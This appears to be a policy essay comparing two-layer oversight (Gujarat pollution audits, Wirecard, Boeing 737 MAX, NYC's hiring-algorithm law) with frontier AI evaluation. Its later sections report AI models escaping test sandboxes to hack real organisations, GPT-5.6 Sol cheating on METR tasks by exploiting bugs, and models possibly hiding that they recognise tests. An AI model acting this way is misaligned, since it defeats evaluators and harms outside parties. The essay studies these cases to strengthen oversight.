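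Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board didn't trust the reports, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement thrown out, arguing that the board never followed up. This is close to the equilibrium in the chain model in which both monitors do nothing. But the board still made its own inspections, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants at least once.

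The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, which could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings by visiting the plant unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be checked, but not which ones. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

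Duflo and colleagues also back-checked some plants outside the reform to find out how honest ordinary audits were. The legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

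The table shows results for all pollutants near the end of the second year. The last row is calculated from the published estimates, on the assumption that every violation an auditor reported was real.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Share of real violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

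The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Reports that a pollutant was within the limit were wrong about a third of the time with ordinary audits and about one time in twelve with reformed ones.

Some firms audited both reformed and ordinary plants in the same season, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly at the reformed ones, so better auditors don't explain the difference. They couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the sample was too small to test each alone. Still, reported pollution at reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more honest at ordinary plants once they realised that those plants could be back-checked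 too.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

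The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report put them at much greater risk of penalties from the board than other plants. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants at less than one and a half times the limit.

This looks like the product *x* × *y* in the chain model, with honest auditing worth most where enforcement is strongest. But the researchers randomised only the audits, not the penalties, and very dirty plants could also have had cheaper ways to reduce pollution. The same team was increasing government inspections at some of the plants at the time, so it could in principle have tested whether honest audits achieve more when inspectors come more often. Duflo and colleagues left those plants out of their pollution estimates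 to make the results easier to interpret, so the estimates don't show this.

A tentative calculation put the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues cautioned that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the gains might fade if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. Plants could also escape the reform by not filing a report. About 30% filed none each year, even under the reformed system, although the board could legally close them for it. Some of these plants had a legitimate claim to exemption, but the results suggest that some very dirty plants also failed to file.

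### More inspections in Gujarat

In the other half of the project, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the rate of government inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the paper reported that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but it found no increase in the board's chance of identifying extreme polluters. An agency that judged itself by the number of inspections and citations would have considered the programme a success.

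The likely reason is that the board had been choosing its targets well. When it could decide which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. According to simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about pollution.

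The audit reform made existing checks more honest, while the inspection programme added checks of a less useful kind, so the results don't show that private audits work and public inspections don't. Moreover, the private audits had their effect because plants feared the public board.

The result qualifies the earlier advice that an enforcer should commit to a rate of inspections. An agency that promises a number of inspections should stay free to choose most of the targets. Honest audit reports would help it choose better, so the obvious next experiment is to let inspectors use reformed audits to pick targets. If the models are right, auditors and inspectors would then be complements.

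### Wirecard

Germany's formal chain of private and public monitors failed badly with Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main 30-member share index. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved the company's financial statements for about a decade.

Two monitors besides the auditor could examine Wirecard's accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body recognised by the government, examined the accounts of listed companies. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work. In early 2019, the Financial Times reported a whistleblower's allegations of false accounting at Wirecard. BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts, but the panel hadn't finished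 when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later. Meanwhile, BaFin banned investors for two months from making new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

The auditor failed to detect the fraud, but by 2019 the public enforcer, BaFin, no longer needed it to, because outsiders had published warnings. BaFin's failure is better described as misplaced reliance, because it waited for a small private panel that was equipped to examine accounts but not to investigate fraud. BaFin said the law barred it from taking over while the panel was working. If so, the legislature was partly at fault. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the case in November 2020 and found that BaFin and the panel disagreed about what each of them was supposed to do when fraud was suspected. It added that confidentiality rules may have hindered them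 from sharing information.

In the models' terms, BaFin acted as if the panel were much more likely to find a fraud than it was. Germany responded by abolishing the panel, and since January 2022 BaFin alone has been responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. This removed the confusion over roles, but it also left no second examiner between a company's auditor and the regulator.

### Boeing 737 MAX

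The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees are less independent than private auditors, since they work for the company whose product they check. The FAA relies on them because it could not easily hire enough engineers who know an aircraft as well as its makers do.

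Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but key FAA certification engineers said they did not. A House committee found that Boeing withheld the results of a 2012 simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the outcome catastrophic. The committee also described cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on safety concerns.

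Somebody at Boeing had therefore detected the danger years before the first crash. The FAA didn't learn enough to judge it, because it relied on the company to say which parts of the design needed attention. Its reliance was misplaced, as BaFin's was, but the FAA didn't know what to ask, whereas BaFin could read the allegations in a newspaper. Landes and Posner's exception for an enforcer with a "corner" on incriminating information fits Boeing's own checkers fairly well.

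After the first crash, the FAA also failed to respond adequately to a risk it knew about. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. More detection wouldn't have helped at that point. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and gave manufacturers more duties to disclose safety-critical information.

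### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent in subject matter. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses an automated tool to evaluate candidates must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties that start at $500.

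The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different races and genders. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. In American practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. However, the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, called this a faulty "theory of change". Groves also reported that, after lobbying by large employers and vendors, the duty to commission audits moved from the companies that make the tools to the employers that use them.

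Few audits appeared. Groves identified only around 20 employers that had published one. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched more widely and had collected 44 reports by early November 2024, covering 116 audits and about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. These figures don't measure the rate of compliance, because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that owes no audit. An employer owes none if it uses no such tool or decides that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions.

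Most of the published audits showed ratios above the usual threshold, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below it. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers inferred that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones. A bad audit is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination, so a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring Local Law 144 is the smaller risk. If so, liability for discrimination was discouraging employers from publishing audits, and stronger enforcement of discrimination law would discourage them further unless the penalty for not publishing also rose.

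The public enforcer did little to raise that penalty. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, in a review summarised by Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential instances that the department had missed. These may turn out not to be violations, so they don't give an exact failure rate, but the gap is too large to be reassuring. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

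The department relied heavily on complaints, but the law gave candidates little chance to make them. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller's office said the department had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. Candidates often didn't know that a tool had screened them. Those who did call the city's 311 hotline might not have reached the right place, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls were misdirected, according to N'dure. The department also failed to use technical help available elsewhere in the city government. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

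The first problem in this case was a lack of consequences. A bad audit result had no automatic effect, and employers could usually publish nothing safely. The department was also weak at detecting violations, so employers avoided even the small penalties in the law. There was little misplaced reliance on audits, since hardly any existed. In the chain model, this city had too little of both *x* and *y*. The law did have some good effects. Groves found that it had created a standard test, and auditors said that some companies had adopted wider safeguards that they might not have adopted otherwise.

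The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check of the public enforcer instead of a private auditor. In New York, the government body needed checking just as much as the private auditors did, although proposals for an "auditor of auditors" in AI usually assume that the government body is the more reliable layer.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Wirecard, Boeing and Local Law 144 are well known because something went wrong. Such cases can show how a two-layer system fails but not how often, because the many audits and aircraft certifications that went well don't prompt inquiries. The Gujarat experiments don't have this problem, so they deserve the most weight on how auditors respond to incentives.

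As in Gujarat before the reform, an AI developer that wants an audit generally chooses the auditor and pays for the work, either directly or through its control of the next contract. AI evaluators are probably more committed to their work than the Gujarat auditors who sold readings for less than the cost of taking them. But the Gujarat result didn't depend on finding better people. The same audit firms behaved differently at the same time depending on how they were paid and checked, which suggests that AI evaluators' integrity may not be enough.

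Applying the reform to AI would be harder because there are so few developers. Gujarat had 473 plants in the study and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, a 20% back-check would cover about one audit annually, and a careless auditor could go years without being caught. Repeating a random 20% of the tests within *every* audit would make more sense, and would be closer to what happened in Gujarat, where colleges checked individual readings. Random assignment would also be awkward because only a handful of auditors are qualified, and several already work for the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and AI is surely one of them.

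Duflo and colleagues thought that reputation might work better in a small market with a few prominent auditors than in one with dozens of obscure ones. But they noted that in recent American experience, even very concentrated markets, such as the one for credit ratings, hadn't kept reporting reliable. EY's record at Wirecard is another reason not to rely on an auditor's prominence.

Measurement is the more serious difficulty. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two competent teams sampling the same pipe should get similar results. When auditors' figures were far below the back-checks, always in the plant's favour, the explanation was obvious. Apollo's claims about OpenAI, such as that training did not reward subversion, have no agreed unit or limit. Two careful teams could disagree about them because they used different tests, so a failed back-check wouldn't show which team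 had been careless, and nobody could fairly pay auditors by their accuracy. A settled measure isn't sufficient, since New York's impact ratio was clear and employers didn't publish it, but it is hard to see how back-checks could work without one.

A test of an AI model is easier to repeat than a factory inspection. A developer can save the exact version of the model that an auditor tested, along with the prompts and settings, and give them to a second team months later. The colleges in Gujarat arrived days after the auditor, when the plant might have been burning different fuel or running at a different rate. Saving the model helps only with tests of the model itself, and a back-checker would still have to observe at the company whether staff follow its safety procedures.

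Boeing is the closest comparison in other ways. A few companies make a product that hardly anyone outside them fully understands, serious failures are rare but can kill many people, and the regulator depends on the company's engineers to learn what has changed. The FAA had decades of certification experience and could have grounded the aircraft at any time. AI enforcers have much less experience, and they have comparable powers in only a few places, so they are even more likely than the FAA was to miss a danger that a developer's own staff have already found.

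## Does a second check catch what the first one missed?

Boeing and the FAA both checked the 737 MAX, but the FAA saw mostly what Boeing chose to show it. Redundancy, or having more than one body check the same thing, can catch less than expected for this reason, even when the checkers are competent and honest.

Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) makes the classic argument for redundancy in government. Reformers of his day treated overlap between agencies as waste. In reply, Landau, a political scientist, cited the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that engineers could build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts if they added enough spares. Landau wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). He also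 argued that an organisation with the smallest possible number of parts couldn't detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Likewise, if a lone auditor misses a flaw, nobody else is there to notice that the audit was wrong.

Farnam Street quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. A car has two brake circuits, and each fails one time in ten. Both fail one time in a hundred, and with a third circuit the car loses its brakes one time in a thousand. These odds hold only if the circuits fail independently. If they all draw fluid from one tank, a leak in the tank can disable all three.

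### Checks that fail together

Suppose an auditor and an enforcer each miss 40% of serious problems. If they fail independently, the enforcer misses 40% of what the auditor missed, so 16% of problems escape both. If they tend to miss the same problems, the enforcer might miss 80% of what the auditor missed, and then 32% escape both. The enforcer misses 40% of problems overall in both cases, but it catches an extra 24% of problems in the first case and 8% in the second.

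A second check that misses more problems overall can therefore catch more of those the first one missed. If an auditor misses 40% of problems, an enforcer misses 70%, and their failures are unrelated, 28% of problems escape both. That is fewer than the 32% that escape when the enforcer misses only 40% but has blind spots similar to the auditor's.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much either. The 32% could arise if about 31% of problems are invisible to this kind of check, whoever performs it, and each checker misses about 13% of the rest by chance. A third checker would then reduce the share that escapes from 32% to 31%, and further checkers would catch almost nothing more.

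Checkers who work separately can still miss the same problems, because some problems are hard for everybody. Knight and Leveson showed this for software in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI evaluators come from a small field and read the same papers, so they probably have at least as much in common as those students did.

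### Guards and nurses

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. He accepted that adding independent backup parts can make a system more reliable (see Institutional Investor, *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*), but guards are not independent parts. A larger force is more likely to include someone who would help an attacker, and one insider may be able to defeat all the other guards. This is a shared failure, in which one cause makes several checks fail at once. Guards may also relax because they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

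Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system to test the effects of adding guards. Shared failure could make extra guards counterproductive. Diffusion of responsibility wasted effort and made shared failure worse, while riskier conduct alone did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but ranking the three problems in that order seems sensible for AI too, where evidence of riskier conduct is also the thinnest.

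Diffusion of responsibility overlaps with the strategic reduction of effort in the earlier models, but a checker can also relax without deciding to. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modeled the strategic version, in which a politician chooses how many agencies should do the same task. Duplication can help her when the agencies' goals differ from her own. It helps less when one agency already shares her goals, because the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies may then achieve less than one. By this logic, a second evaluator adds least where a government already has one it can trust to do the job.

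Better measurements come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers led to fewer errors than one. It rated only three of the studies as good, and only one of those found a significant reduction in errors.

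Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, suggest a reason. They watched nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those got an independent one. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurse who prepared the drug shared information that could influence the second nurse, such as the calculated dose. Required double checks had no significant association with fewer errors. When nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower, although nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

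A small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more encouraging. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, all the pairs who had to double-check noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. A second checker can help, but two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

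None of these studies isolates diffusion of responsibility. A nurse who agrees with a colleague's figure may trust the colleague or be in a hurry, without feeling any less responsible. The hospital evidence does show that requiring a second check doesn't by itself make that check independent. The same problem could arise in AI if an evaluator reads the developer's safety conclusions before starting to test.

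### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks to test how well AI models can attack them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during these tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all the breaches were part of the same issue. The test environments had live internet access that they should not have had. In CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta attributes its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google was the last to disclose, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says that Google's three incidents dated from May.

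Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario that the company had used with several customers. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

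Four companies that looked separate depended on one supplier. Suppose that any supplier has a 10% chance of making a serious set-up error in a given year. The chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 1 in 10,000 if they use four independent suppliers, and 1 in 10 if they share one. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 a year in both cases, but when a shared supplier makes an error, there is no unaffected developer whose results could reveal it.

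The incidents show how an error in a shared test reaches everyone who uses it, although they were failures to contain the models and don't show that Irregular's tests missed a dangerous ability. A public benchmark, a standard set of problems on which many evaluators test models, would spread an error in the same way. If the answer key is wrong, or the answers have leaked into a model's training data, ten evaluators will report the same mistaken score and appear to confirm one another.

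Several people could have found Irregular's error earlier. Anthropic says that it arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies and that neither knew the models could reach the internet. It also says that both could have examined their logs more thoroughly. Sabin cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. This is the closest thing in AI to a documented case of diffused responsibility, though misunderstanding how a test works differs from assuming that somebody else is watching it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models offline was a matter of "basic control measures".

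Riskier conduct is harder to find here. Developers turned off some safeguards during these tests to measure the models' full abilities. This is safe only if the test environment contains the model, so the developers were relying on one protection when they removed another. But they removed the safeguards for the purpose of the tests, which makes this weak evidence that feeling protected made anyone reckless.

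Anthropic found its three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 past test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Irregular then told the other developers, so sharing a supplier also let one customer's discovery reach the rest quickly.

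The search worked because someone had a new question about the old records. A random back-check like those used in Gujarat would have done much worse. The three incidents involved only six runs, four of them in a single incident. A random 20% sample would have had a 74% chance of including at least one of the six runs, but only about a 2% chance of including at least one from each incident. Random samples are good at exposing auditors who are consistently careless, but they often miss rare events.

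### The same model at a public and a private evaluator

Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI's models went beyond the test environment at both Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a public evaluator. Institute staff detected unusual data transfers out of their research systems during a routine evaluation.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a more informative case, because it acted against real targets in tests at both Irregular and the institute. In the Irregular test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Early on, the model reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but later concluded that the internet it had reached wasn't real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In the institute's test,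 the evaluators had allowed the models to use the internet, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

The institute's result therefore makes it harder to blame everything on Irregular's misconfiguration. It doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, since the model may have held some other false belief about the institute's test. But the second test was informative because its conditions were different. Repeating Irregular's test under the same conditions would have provided almost no evidence about whether the misconfiguration was to blame.

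The two bodies also reported differently. The institute named the models, said how many incidents it detected and when, and promised an independent review. Irregular gave no total. One comparison can't show that public evaluators are generally more open, especially because Irregular's customers also had a say in what became public and when. It also isn't a controlled comparison of what the two can detect, which would require both to test the same version of a model without seeing each other's results and then publish all their findings.

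### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much depends on the judge even when nobody disputes the evidence. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

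GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of a task instead of solving it. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR (2026) reported how the score changes with the way cheating is counted.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
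| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the tasks honestly if it hadn't found shortcuts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them loses data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

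A second judge could add a lot here without running new tests, by using the transcripts to decide separately which attempts were cheating and how to count them. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, such a judge could have told readers how much it depended on those decisions. METR was open enough to do this itself, so the case shows how much a second opinion could add, but it doesn't show that outsiders would usually judge better. Anthropic's plan to give METR all the transcripts from the Irregular incidents would be a more direct test.

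METR found its own measurement unreliable but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable inference, but it relies partly on the company METR was evaluating. A regulator that read both OpenAI's report and METR's might mistake them for independent confirmations.

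OpenAI also supplied the model versions METR tested, a guide to setting up the tests and answers to a questionnaire. METR needs some of this to test the model competently. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, as they did for METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. If a developer has this right over every evaluator it invites, adding evaluators protects the public less than their number suggests, because the developer can block such conclusions from all of them.

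Another evaluator, Apollo, complicated one of METR's findings. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches cheating would probably catch worse behaviour too. But Apollo found that the model was far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say it was being tested. Transformer explains that the model could be worse at recognising tests, or could recognise them and not say so. METR had observed the model reasoning about the test environment a good deal. The two findings are compatible, because Apollo was comparing two models and METR was describing one, but METR's observation casts some doubt on the explanation that the model is just worse at recognising tests.

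A model's ability to recognise tests is a potentially serious source of shared failure. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of an evaluation, public and private evaluators will both see good behaviour, however independent they are of each other. Using several different tests may not help, because the model may recognise them all.

Records of real use are a partial answer. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to samples of real conversations between users and an earlier model. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. METR argued that tests before release cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading detection, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

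### Which duplicates are worth paying for?

Repeating a test with the same access and scoring rules rarely finds enough new problems to justify the price, so a government that wants to catch more dangers should spend the money on something else. Repetition is mainly useful for keeping the original tester honest, and repeating a random sample of tests is enough for that.

Rechecking existing records is usually worth the little money and time it takes. Transcripts cost little to store, and Anthropic searched 141,006 of them in about two days. A second check is most useful when scoring involves judgement, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or when a new incident suggests a question that nobody had asked before. This kind of check complements the original test because it depends on the evidence the tester collected. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson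 Public Radio that evaluators should share their work so that others can assess its quality.

Evidence from a different source costs more, but it is what I would pay most for. It might come from monitoring a model in real use, from a test that another contractor built, or from internal records that the developer didn't select. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, which is about military planning, lists "true redundancy" and "portfolio diversification" as separate types, and AI oversight needs diversification more. Two checks that find completely different problems are neither complements nor substitutes. Their findings add up, and improving one check doesn't change the value of the other.

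At the start of 2026, the best AI audits reached only the first of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and the top two were not yet feasible. Auditors at the lower levels depend more heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. That would make evaluators less dependent on information the developer has selected, though they could still use the same methods and all want to be invited back.

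The hospital studies suggest that the order of work matters too. An enforcer needs audit findings to know where to look, but inspectors who read an auditor's conclusions first may just confirm them. The enforcer could use the findings to choose which developers to inspect, then withhold the auditor's conclusions from its own testers until they have recorded theirs. This takes almost no extra effort and preserves much of the value of a second check.

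Duplicate checks also raise the developer's costs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that overlapping agencies raised compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. For AI, this is a reason to let several bodies use the same set of records while still drawing their own conclusions.

Some duplication protects against dishonesty as well as error. Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance, but pointed out that having more of them allows a two-person rule, so that no insider can act alone. A similar rule would suit dangerous AI tests if the two people have different jobs. The contractor could confirm that a model can't reach the internet, and the developer could try to prove the contractor wrong before the test begins.

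## Which checks suit private auditors and which suit government?

Repeating another body's tests is often wasteful, so private auditors and government bodies should mostly divide the work between them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for dividing it, based on nine fields in which auditors already check risky products or sensitive systems. They split an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence, and a different body can take each part. They also distinguished four kinds of auditor: a public body, an outsider appointed by the government, an outsider chosen by the developer, and the developer's own staff.

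### A three-step method

The first step in assigning a check is to judge how critical it is. A check is more critical if a failure could badly hurt people outside the company, if the risks are poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the evidence would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Independence matters most for critical checks, so a public body or a government-appointed auditor should do them. A developer should select its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

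The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could acquire them at a reasonable cost. Private firms are better suited to doing a large number of audits, because they can hire faster than a government. A slower public body may be able to keep up if there are only a few developers. Public concern also helps, because it makes politicians more willing to fund public bodies.

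The last step is to match each check to an auditor. Public bodies can obtain security clearances and legal powers but find it hard to expand quickly. Government-appointed specialists have a reason to do careful work if the government reappoints the careful ones. Auditors chosen by the developer are flexible but tempted to be lenient. The developer's own staff know the product best but share the company's interests.

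By this method, government is better suited to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible harm is enormous, the test is expensive, and a detailed result might itself help an attacker. A private firm can check whether a company followed its own procedure before releasing a model, since that mainly requires reading documents and interviewing staff.

### What nine fields suggest

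Eight of the nine cases are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, credit ratings, company accounts, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each factor as low, medium or high, using rough public measures. For example, they judged the sensitivity of information by the secrecy rules that apply to it, and the cost of verification by how intrusive the tests are.

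Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in the more critical and more concentrated industries. In nuclear cybersecurity, where an accident could be catastrophic, public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with the plants' own staff. Radio devices are far more numerous and less dangerous, so private auditors check them under the oversight of public bodies. The pattern is loose, though. Stein and colleagues rated an electricity grid failure as catastrophic, yet the grid's federal regulator mainly sets cybersecurity standards and leaves most of the checking to others.

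Stein and colleagues considered three types of AI audit. Governance audits examine how a company manages risk, security audits examine how well it protects its models and data, and model audits test the models themselves. Governance audits and most security audits resemble work private firms already do in other industries. They would leave these audits to a private market in which government accredits the auditors and penalises bad work.

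One paper proposes dividing model audits by level of access. A "black-box" tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. A "white-box" tester can also examine its internal workings, and "gray-box" access falls in between. Private firms could run black-box benchmarks, while public bodies would be directly involved in gray- and white-box tests for critical risks. One heading in the paper assigns "Gray- and Black-Box" tests to public bodies, but this is evidently a slip, because the abstract and the text under the heading both say gray- and white-box.

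This division could change over time. In several of the cases, including aviation and medical software, public bodies used their access to learn to write standard procedures. Private auditors could then take over some of the work.

The method's main limit, which Stein and colleagues acknowledged, is that it describes how existing regimes divide the work without measuring whether they do it well. They assumed that oversight works when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. That is plausible, but a sceptic would want evidence for it. Aviation ranks second for public involvement in their comparison, but the FAA still depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the 737 MAX needed attention.

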